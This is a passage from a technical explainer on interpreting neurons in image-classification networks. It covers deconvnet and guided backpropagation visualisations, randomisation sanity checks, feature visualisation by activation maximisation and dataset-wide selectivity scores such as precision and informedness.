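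For each feature map, they also drew the nine strongest responses in the ImageNet validation images, rather than just one. One map in layer 5 responded to nine patches that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet pictures showed that all nine had grass in the background. As a check, they slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the total activity of the strongest layer-5 map. This activity dropped when the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture. The test is good evidence about where in the photograph the map was responding, and it doesn't depend on how the deconvnet picture looks. It is weaker evidence about which details in that region the map needs, because the square hides all of them at once.

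### Why higher layers needed a photograph

Springenberg and colleagues visualised a network without max pooling. It shrank the grid by moving some filters more than one pixel at a time, so there were no switches to record, and they could run the deconvnet without a photograph. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones.

Their explanation is that neurons in low layers tolerate little variation, so one pattern can represent what activates each neuron. Neurons in higher layers respond to many different versions of a thing, and "there is no single image maximally activating those neurons". A picture of such a neuron has to show one version, which depends on the photograph used to make the picture. For example, a single drawing of the dog neuron that responds to an ear or a snout would have to leave one out or blend the two.

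If this is right, pictures made from different photographs will differ even when the neuron has a stable preference. But the failure in higher layers doesn't prove this explanation, since the deconvnet may be the cause. Simonyan and colleagues had already produced recognisable pictures for output neurons without a photograph, by searching for an image with a high class score.

Guided backpropagation worked without switches in the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of open and closed gates replaced them. If so, the gates carry the photograph's layout into the picture, as switches do in a deconvnet.

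### What guided backpropagation draws with random weights

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what the three rules produce in an untrained network. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero.

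For a given patch of the image, about half of the random filters have a positive weighted sum and are on. These filters point in many different directions, but each fits the patch at least slightly. When we average them, the parts that don't fit the patch cancel, so the average points in the direction of the patch.

Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are on, using only the positive weights from those neurons to the output. With positive multipliers, the sum points in the same direction as the average of those filters, which matches the patch, so each patch is reproduced and the overlapping patches add up to the image. For the gradient, the weights to the output are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. A deconvnet without pooling has positive multipliers but also includes the filters that are off, so the filters cancel.

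We can check this with a constructed example that has a two-pixel patch and eight neurons. Two neurons share each of the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), one with an output weight of 1 and the other with −1. Each pair cancels, so the network's output is zero for every patch. For the patch (1, 0), the first two filters are on.

| Rule | What it adds up | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
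| Deconvnet | (1, 1) + (1, −1) + (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) + (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation reproduces the patch, although the output doesn't depend on the patch at all. The copy is crude because there are so few filters, and the patch (1, 0.5) would also give (2, 0).

Nie and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of filters an accurate copy needs, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs each neuron has. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, which have 27 inputs, they estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected neuron on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the bound is more than 5,000 times higher. This is why they name local connections, along with the ReLU in the backward pass, as a cause of the clear pictures.

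The proof also assumes that all patches have about the same length, and it ignores the image's borders. In real photographs, the lengths differ. Because the formula divides each patch by its length, the picture should look like the photograph with more contrast in its faint areas. For deeper networks, the proof assumes layers so wide that no single weight affects a gate much.

Max pooling changes the deconvnet's result by supplying the selection that its own rule lacks. The largest number in a block is nearly always above zero, so the switches send the signal only to filters that were on. They don't reproduce the selection perfectly, which may explain the odd texture in deconvnet pictures.

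The experimental results match the theory. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation was the only one of the three methods that produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons, all three produced noise. Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and gave the fully connected network 70,000 hidden neurons, but the picture was still worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. When they added max pooling to the convolutional network, the deconvnet's picture became recognisable too.

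Nie and colleagues also tested VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. With random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient gave noise. Training changed the pictures from the first two methods mainly by removing patches of the photograph that lacked the patterns the filters had learned. They then copied trained weights into a random network, starting from the lowest layer. More of the photograph disappeared with each additional convolutional stage, but training the fully connected layers made almost no further difference.

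The remaining details of the picture depend little on which neuron it is meant to explain. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues drew pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, in both the trained and the random network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but had little effect on the other two pictures.

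The theory for trained networks is less rigorous than the one for random networks. It assumes that all neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture, because two randomly picked neurons had very similar weight histograms. But two neurons can have the same weights attached to different inputs, so similar histograms alone don't justify the assumption, and the experiments are better evidence than this theory.

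The result for random networks also suggests another reason why Springenberg and colleagues couldn't produce pictures of neurons in the higher layers without a photograph. Their deconvnet had no switches, and a deconvnet without switches produces noise in a random network. Their trained network may have had a milder form of the same problem, regardless of what its neurons responded to.

### Randomising a trained network

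Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original. If a map stays the same while the network loses everything it has learned, the map can't be showing what the network learned. They used Inception v3, a large network for ImageNet, and small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing.

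Guided backpropagation maps did not change however much of the network was randomised, while plain gradient maps changed substantially. For gradient times input, the method behind the learning images, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and measures that ignore the sign of pixel values remained high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

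To find out why, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and multiplied them by a fixed input. The structure of the input dominated the product, especially when most of the pixels were zero. For example, suppose that a fifth of a digit's pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, and multiply the digit by two unrelated sets of normally distributed weights. The absolute values of the two products have a correlation of about 0.58, because the products are zero in the same places. If we keep the signs, the correlation is zero on average.

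They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, yet digits were still clearly visible in their gradient-times-input maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same for a handwritten 3 and describes a modification of gradient times input that removes the digit from the map.

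The plain gradient also has this problem to some extent. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU, and an output that sums the whole feature map. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU gates are open. This pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the gradient map looks like an edge drawing. The edges remain visible because the output weights are all 1. In the random networks that Nie and colleagues studied, the output weights had random signs, which cancelled such structure.

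### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can distort a comparison between a trained and a random network. On tasks designed to remove these factors, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. It is therefore unclear how much of guided backpropagation's original failure was due to the method and how much to the task.

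Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that a randomised network is no longer the network anyone wants to explain. They tested the methods on an unmodified network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects, such as what colour a certain object is. Since the question determines which object matters, they could measure the share of each map that fell on that object. The averages below are for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

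| Method | Share on the relevant object | Share on all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 |

About four fifths of the attribution that guided backpropagation placed on objects was on the relevant one. A method that only copied the image would have spread it over all of them, so the signal from the output clearly affected the picture in this network. Arras and colleagues suggest that the result differs from those for ordinary classifiers because an ordinary classifier processes an image in much the same way for every class until its last layer, while in their network the question changes the processing earlier.

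Their results don't refute the finding for VGG-16, which is an ordinary classifier. They also chose the best settings for each method on these same simple questions, and they measured which part of the image a map highlights, which is only part of what a neuron has learned. But the claim that guided backpropagation only recovers the image is too strong in general.

Arras and colleagues note that their pixels ran from 0 to 1, so the grey background had a value well above zero. If they had shifted the scale to put the average at zero, gradient times input would have been close to zero across the background and would probably have scored better. The shade that counts as zero partly determines how much of an image appears in a gradient-times-input map.

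Researchers still use randomisation tests, but more cautiously. The top-down version in particular has drawn criticism, for example in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges these shortcomings and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks for at least one randomisation result and advises against basing strong claims about a network's reasoning solely on a method that is largely insensitive to the network's weights.

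The choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome of a randomisation test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map appeared to fail clearly by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps from before and after full randomisation. But the overlap between their top tenth of image patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, the constructed maps (10, 12, 10, 8) and (10, 8, 10, 12) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 although their patterns are opposite. Anyone who compares effective weights between images by cosine similarity can avoid this problem by subtracting each map's average first.

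A map that looks like edges isn't necessarily independent of training either. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, but maps made with random network weights had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals over 100 ImageNet images, and the selected regions hardly overlapped.

### What a likeness to the input can show

The cause of the likeness differs between methods, and so does the kind of network in which it appears without training.

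| Method | Random convolutional network | Random fully connected network | Main source of the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise, or edges if output weights share a sign | Noise | Pattern of gates |
| Gradient times input | Input visible | Input visible on a black background | Multiplication by the pixels |
| Deconvnet | Input visible with max pooling, otherwise noise | Noise | Switches and the backward ReLU |
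| Guided backpropagation | Input visible | Noise at practical sizes | Gates, the backward ReLU and local connections |

The image-recovery theorem can't explain why Dou and colleagues saw digits in the learning images of fully connected neurons, because it concerns a different backward rule. Without local connections, that rule gives noise at any practical size. The digits are visible because the method for making learning images multiplies by the input digit. The test by Adebayo and colleagues does apply to learning images, and it shows that a visible digit isn't evidence that the network was trained.

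The effect of training on a learning image appears in the signs and relative sizes of its values, which indicate which strokes raise or lower the neuron's response and by how much. Dou and colleagues' count of active pixels discards this information, and their distances also depend on the size of the weights and of the receptive field.

Drawing v(x) alone would show the effect of training on a fully connected neuron more directly. In a random fully connected network this picture is noise, so a recognisable shape in a trained network would have to come from training.

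Deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures are informative when they leave out parts of the image that a random network's picture would keep. With random weights, a deconvnet with max pooling tends to reproduce whatever is in the patch. In the trained network, its pictures for the layer-5 map that responded to grass kept the grass and left out the foreground objects in nine different photographs. This shared pattern is evidence that the map learned to respond to grass rather than to the foreground objects.

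## Pictures of what a neuron prefers across all images

The pictures discussed so far each start from a chosen photograph. Activation maximisation instead searches for an image that makes a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the results are usually called feature visualisations. If the neuron has a constant preference, this search is a more direct way to find it, because the picture isn't tied to one input.

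### Climbing towards a stronger response

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as finding the image x that maximises

f(x) − R(x)

where f(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural. The network's weights stay frozen, and only the pixels change. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe the basic search, which is called gradient ascent:

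1. Start from an image, usually random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Repeat. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps.

For an active ReLU neuron, the gradient is the effective weight vector v(x), so each step adds a small multiple of v(x) to the image. When a gate flips, v(x) changes, and the next steps move the image in a new direction.

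We can try this on the toy network's neuron C, which adds the outputs of A (weights 1 and 1) and B (weights −1 and 2). Each step adds a tenth of the effective weights to the pixels, which we keep between 0 and 1.

| Starting image | Effective weights at the start | Final image | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 3 | 0.6, 1.0 | 3.0 |

In the first search, both pixels get brighter until the first one reaches its limit. B's gate opens when the image is (1.0, 0.6), and from then on only the second pixel changes the output. In the second search, B is on from the start, so the first pixel never changes. Both final images give C's highest possible output. They have the same second pixel, which C needs, but different first pixels, which make no difference once B is on. Running the search from several starting images can therefore show which changes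 to an image leave a neuron's output the same, as well as what the neuron prefers.

A first-layer neuron's effective weights are constant, so among images of limited length (norm), the one that produces the strongest response is proportional to those weights. For a first-layer fully connected neuron, every starting point therefore leads to the same picture, although the neuron's learning image shows a different digit for each input.

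Without a regulariser, the search tends to produce noise that strongly excites the neuron but that people can't interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the gradient often has large components in fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which natural photographs mostly lack. Common remedies include blurring the image between steps, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) and shifting the image slightly at each step (jitter). Zhu and Cangelosi store the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels.

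These remedies also affect the picture, so a smooth outline or a natural colour may come from the regulariser. Some methods use a separate image generator to keep the picture realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that it is then unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### Edges, colours and curves in the early layers

The network best studied in this way is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes the project to reverse engineer it as the origin of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their answers. Researchers on that project treat a whole feature map as one "neuron", which matters little here because every position in the map has the same preference,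 applied to its own patch of the image.

They sorted the 1,056 feature maps of the first five layers into families, based on feature visualisations, photographs and the weights between layers.

| Layer | Typical families |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges at a particular angle, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | Edges regardless of their exact position or which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
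| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | Object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, crude heads |

Some of these families are only convenient groupings, and many maps were examined only briefly. But similar trends appear in other networks. Zhu and Cangelosi found edges and fine textures in the early layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, then repeating patterns such as honeycombs, and finally fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

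The curve family in mixed3b is the most thoroughly checked. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten feature maps that each prefer curves at a different angle. Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety among the images. They then ran tests that don't depend on optimised images, several on a single map, 3b:379.

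- **Photographs at every level of response.** They sampled patches of photographs across the map's whole range of pre-activations. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Pre-activations near zero mostly came from straight lines or patches without arcs. The most negative ones came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.
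- **Labelling without seeing the responses.** Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The labels matched different levels of response well.
- **Changes of angle.** Each map's response rises and falls smoothly around its preferred angle. As one map's response fades, another's begins.
- **Drawn curves.** Simple computer-drawn curves raised responses by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and a wide range of radii worked. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

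The results are less clear for weak responses. Map 3b:379 is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata noticed no curve in many of the weakly activating patches. Weighted by the size of the response, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the total. The researchers think much of the rest is faint curves missed in labelling, because curves appeared when they drew what had driven the neuron in those patches. But they made the drawings by activation maximisation on the layer below, which also has curve detectors, so the drawings aren't fully independent evidence. They also found that tiny changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

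Even so, the main result is well supported. *Curve Circuits* (2021) adds a different kind of test, using artificial curve neurons with hand-set weights. These neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and angles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also uses drawn patterns to test a second early family of neurons, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

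The family of curve detectors has gaps at some angles, and Gorton found detectors for several of the missing angles in combinations of neurons. The same layer also contains "double curve" maps, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton suspects this is a case of superposition.

Mixed3b is well above the first layer, so the effective weights of its neurons on the pixels can change from picture to picture, but its curve detectors keep a stable preference. This stability supports the conclusion of Dou and colleagues that neurons in early convolutional layers detect fixed local features, and the support does not depend on their distances.

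### One preference, several patterns

Like the dog neuron that responds to an ear or a snout, some early neurons have a stable preference but no single template. The neurons in conv2d1 that respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark do so by adding the outputs of pairs of opposite edge detectors. For example, a two-pixel patch could feed two first-layer neurons, D with weights 1 and −1 and E with weights −1 and 1. Neuron F adds their outputs.

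| Patch | Output of D | Output of E | Effective weights of F | Output of F | Learning image of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | blank |

F has a simple preference for an edge between the two pixels. But the first two patches give it opposite effective weights, with a cosine similarity of −1, and its learning image for each patch is an exact copy of that patch. By the 2023 distance measure, F follows its input perfectly. Comparing effective weights would show that the driving pattern varies, but not whether the preference varies.

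Neuroscientists found cells like F in the visual cortex and call them complex cells. They respond to stripes of a certain width and angle, wherever the light and dark bars fall (the phase of the stripes). Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, showed that ordinary activation maximisation can miss this tolerance. They simulated an imperfect complex cell that responded at more than 80 per cent of its maximum at every phase. Four of six searches still ended at the same image, whose phase gave a slightly higher response than the others.

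Their solution is to search for several images at once and maximise

total activation + α × (how natural the images are) + λ × (smallest distance between any two images)

They measured the distance between images using the outputs of the preceding layer. They used the smallest distance between any two images rather than the average, because two tight groups of nearly identical images could still have a high average. For each neuron, they chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum, a threshold they set by looking at the results.

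They applied this to layers conv1_2 to conv3_4 of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In conv3_1, the smallest distance between images could at least double for all 256 feature maps, and for some it grew a hundredfold. Neurons in a copy with random weights tolerated much less variation, so the tolerance comes from training.

Cadena and colleagues describe neurons at two extremes. Some respond to a texture wherever it appears, such as a dark grid on a brighter background in any position or rotation. Others respond only when a shape is in a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the receptive field, even if its size and colours vary. Averaging two preferred images pixel by pixel keeps the response of the shape neurons high but sharply reduces that of the texture neurons.

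Maximising a neuron's activation across a whole feature map, rather than at one position, fills the image with repetitions that can hide the position the neuron requires. For example, one shape neuron responds to a circular pattern with rays pointing down and to the left, but the picture for its whole map looks like a field of slanted edges.

ResNet-50, which has skip connections, showed far less tolerance of phase in comparable layers, although it learned the same task about as well. So whether a single template describes an early neuron depends on the network, even among convolutional ones. The VGG-19 results are consistent with those for curve detectors, which respond to curves of many radii regardless of colour. In both cases, the neuron's preference is stable, but a range of patterns satisfies it.

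### Facets of an output neuron

In deeper layers, one neuron can respond to patterns that look entirely different. Nguyen and colleagues call each type of image that activates a neuron a facet. They studied a close variant of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 neurons each, and the output layer, fc8, has one neuron for each of 1,000 classes.

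An ordinary search can mix facets, for example by drawing parts of a red and a green pepper in the same image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each search a hint. For an output neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the outputs of the 4,096 neurons in fc7 for each one.
2. Compress each list of outputs to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a flat map where similar photographs lie close together. (The two techniques are called PCA and t-SNE.)
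3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs closest to its centre.
5. Start activation maximisation from this blurry average.

The pictures for the "grocery store" neuron show rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Those for the "movie theater" neuron show rows of seats facing a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night.

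Each search starts from real photographs, so some of the variety could be left over from the start, like the first pixel in the toy network. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the start matters by using blends of two photographs. The search usually settled on one facet or the other and redrew the details. A search that started from a photograph of one ostrich could end with a picture of several. When they started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, the result looked like a whole pepper. The start influences which facet appears, but the final picture also depends on what the network has learned.

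The researchers set the number of facets to ten by hand, and they consider finding the true number an open question. Some facets also belong to more than one class. For example, the network's top label for one of the "grocery store" pictures was custard apple, with grocery store second.

The "grocery store" neuron shows how a constant preference can look like following the input. Its learning image for a photograph of a shopfront will show parts of the shopfront, while its learning image for a photograph of apples will show parts of the apples. The effective weights will probably differ too. But we know the neuron stands for grocery stores, because training pushed it to respond only to them. For output neurons, Dou and colleagues therefore mistook a variable pattern for a variable preference.

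### Mixed neurons in hidden layers

Nguyen and colleagues used the same method on hidden neurons, starting with the 1,000 of 50,000 validation images that most activated each neuron. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two convolutional layers. From the third layer on, facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. Cadena and colleagues found more variety in early layers, but they searched for it explicitly and used a different network, VGG-19.

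The hidden fully connected layers were harder to interpret. The picture for one neuron in fc6 looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so the researchers first suggested the label "something underwater". But the wider set of images that strongly activated it also contained bells, human faces and trucks.

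For one fc6 neuron, searches that started from averaged faces or cars still ended in something like a turtle with goggles. Another fc6 neuron produced a yellow dog mixed with a bathtub wherever the search began. For output neurons, the final pictures mostly stayed close to the facet they started from. The pictures therefore varied more for output neurons, which have the clearest meaning, than for some hidden neurons that nobody could label. At least some hidden neurons have a dominant pattern that reappears from very different starts, which counts against the claim that fully connected neurons have no fixed features. However, a constant picture should not be treated as proof that a neuron detects a single concept.

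Nguyen and colleagues then tried two methods to find out what these neurons had detected in real photographs. The first, deconvnet, produced pictures that were too noisy to identify the important regions. The second, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the layers to divide a neuron's activation among the pixels. For the turtle-and-diver neuron, it highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels.

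They considered several explanations. The neuron might respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, or to a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles and appears in most of the images. It might also be one part of a distributed code, in which case its picture needn't make sense alone. Their clusters might also have been impure. They concluded that "it is unclear exactly what feature this neuron detects". A round outline would give the neuron one simple preference and a mixture would give it several, so the case doesn't settle the question for fully connected layers.

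Output neurons don't respond only to their own class either. The "ostrich" neuron also responded strongly to some images of leopards and lizards, though searches that started from those images often ended with images of ostriches.

Convolutional layers also contain mixed neurons. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows pictures for the convolutional layers of GoogLeNet from 3a to 5b. The middle layers contain fairly clear detectors for things such as wheels, billiard balls and palm trees. From layer 4d on, some feature maps respond to several unrelated concepts, although others only seem to. For example, a map in 4e that responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros may be detecting their shape. In 5b, the last of these layers, the pictures are mostly "nonsensical collages". This suggests that depth contributes to the mixing, and that convolutional and fully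 connected layers differ less than the 2023 study implies.

### Whether the pictures can be trusted

An optimised image is unlike anything the network saw in training, so a neuron could respond to it for different reasons than it responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on InceptionV1. They compared the activity that each output neuron's visualisation caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0.

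In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. The activations for a visualisation of a cat resembled those for a photograph of a cat about as little as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Facets can't explain this result, because photographs of one class also vary in their facets, and the similarity between those photographs defines the top of the scale. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. They also built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns, with almost no change in accuracy on photographs.

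Suppose someone knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, this information can't guarantee better predictions of the neuron's output for other images than always guessing the midpoint of those two values.

The problem exists even for a simple weighted sum. Suppose one neuron has weights 0.9 and 0.1, another has weights 0.1 and 0.9, and pixels range from 0 to 1. Both neurons have their highest output, 1, for the image (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, for (0, 0). But for the image (1, 0), the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

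However, the proof covers only what can be guaranteed when we know just the two extremes. If we limit the length of the image vector instead of the range of each pixel, the best images for these two neurons are proportional to their weights and clearly different. Searching for several images, as Cadena and colleagues did, also provides more information than finding one maximum. The proof still rules out inferring a neuron's behaviour from a single picture without further checks.

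The failed comparison is a more serious problem for output neurons, because it concerns an ordinary trained network. It doesn't undermine the evidence for curve detectors, which also comes from photographs, drawn curves and hand-built neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and combining them with other methods. The curve studies had already used visualisations in much this way. The pictures of the fc6 and fc7 neurons have no comparable support, since the follow-up checks were inconclusive.

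### How much people learn from the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what a neuron will do. They showed participants reference images for a feature map of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

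| Reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Several strongly and weakly activating images | 82% | 92% |
| One strongly activating image | 65% | 73% |

Photographs worked better in most layers, for both experts and lay people. The photographs had an advantage in this test because the images people had to judge were also photographs. But people usually want to know how a network handles photographs, so the test is reasonable.

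The 82 per cent result supports stable preferences in many convolutional layers, because if a feature map had no stable preference, an image made without reference to the two new photographs couldn't help anyone choose between them. The support is limited to extreme responses, since Borowski and colleagues deliberately picked photographs with very high and very low activations to make the task as easy as possible.

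A harder test is whether people understand which part of an image causes the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), 323 online participants saw two versions of an image, each with a patch covering a different place, and judged which version would still activate the neuron strongly. Geirhos and colleagues cite this study, among others, as evidence that visualisations seem to provide some information but people often struggle to make sense of them.

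### Matching real activations instead of maximising one

VITAL addresses these problems by changing the goal of the search. Görgün and colleagues collect reference photographs, either from a class or from the patches that most activate a hidden neuron. They record how strongly each feature map in selected earlier layers responds at each position. They then adjust an image until its responses, sorted from low to high, match those of the references. If a wheel normally activates a few positions, an image covered in wheels would activate too many and match poorly. For hidden neurons, they also weight each response by its relevance to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird doesn't end up in the picture for a beak detector.

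ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent for MACO, a method from 2023. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6 per cent of VITAL's pictures, 12.9 per cent of MACO's and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. VITAL also did better than MACO in a study with 58 participants, for classes and for hidden neurons. VITAL works on vision transformers too.

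These measures show that the pictures are easier to recognise and that the network represents them more like photographs. VITAL partly addresses the objection from Geirhos and colleagues, because it directly encourages realistic activity in earlier layers. But it also loses some of activation maximisation's independence from photographs. The reference photographs largely determine what the picture can contain, so VITAL is unlikely to reveal a preferred pattern that is missing from them.

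VITAL can also blend facets, because it averages the sorted responses of all its references. For a neuron like the one that responds to turtles, bells and trucks, a single VITAL picture could mix the three even if each facet is clear. Choosing the references from one cluster at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their starting images, would reduce this risk.

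## How single neurons respond over whole datasets

Visualisations of a neuron mostly show what produces its strongest responses. To measure its other responses too, researchers run a whole dataset of labelled photographs through the network and record the neuron's output for each one. This method doesn't generate images, so the result can't come from a regulariser or from multiplying by the pixels. In convolutional layers, researchers usually treat a whole feature map as one neuron and record one number for it.

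### Scoring a neuron's selectivity

The simplest score, class selectivity, compares averages. If μ is the neuron's average output for the class it responds to most, and μ′ is its average output for all other images, the score is

(μ − μ′) / (μ + μ′)

The score is 0 if the two averages are equal and 1 if the neuron is off for every image outside the class. But a neuron can score 1 and still miss most of the class. For example, if it outputs 10 for one in ten photographs of buses and 0 for the remaining buses and all other images, its averages are 1 and 0, which gives a score of 1.

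Precision depends only on a neuron's strongest responses. Researchers take the images that activate the neuron most, often 60 of them, and calculate the share that belongs to a single class. Zhou and colleagues called a neuron an object detector if this share was above 0.75.

Signal detection, a third approach, treats the neuron as a yes-or-no test for the class. We choose a threshold and count an output above it as a yes. The hit rate is the share of the class's images that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Since it depends on the threshold, researchers report its highest value across thresholds.

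*Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores on 5,210 neurons from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Neuron 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer, shows how much the scores can differ. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so its precision was 0.98, which makes it a monarch detector by Zhou and colleagues' criterion. Its class selectivity was 0.92.

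But there were 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the top 60 contained fewer than 5 per cent of them. The neuron's outputs for monarchs covered its whole range, and it was off for 72 of the photographs.

A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in many more photographs of other things. The neuron's highest informedness was 0.82. The second row of the table uses a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent as an example of rates that would give this value.

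| Threshold | Monarchs that pass | Other photographs that pass | Hit rate | Monarchs as a share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 59 | 1 | 4.8% | 98% |
| Lower (illustration) | 1,117 | 57,624 | 90% | 1.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, far more other photographs than monarchs pass the threshold, because there are 580 times as many of them. Gale and colleagues write that over 99 per cent of the photographs above the best threshold were not monarchs, which is slightly more than their other figures allow. This percentage is a share of the photographs that pass, whereas a false-alarm rate is usually a share of all the photographs that are not monarchs. It is so high largely because any one class is rare in a dataset with a thousand classes.

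### Whether hidden layers contain object detectors

None of the neurons that Gale and colleagues examined responded more strongly to every image of one class than to every other image. In fc7, the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of 2,239 neurons had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The researchers then set each neuron's threshold just high enough to exclude every image from other classes. The best neuron's response passed that threshold for only 8 per cent of the images in its class, monarch butterflies.

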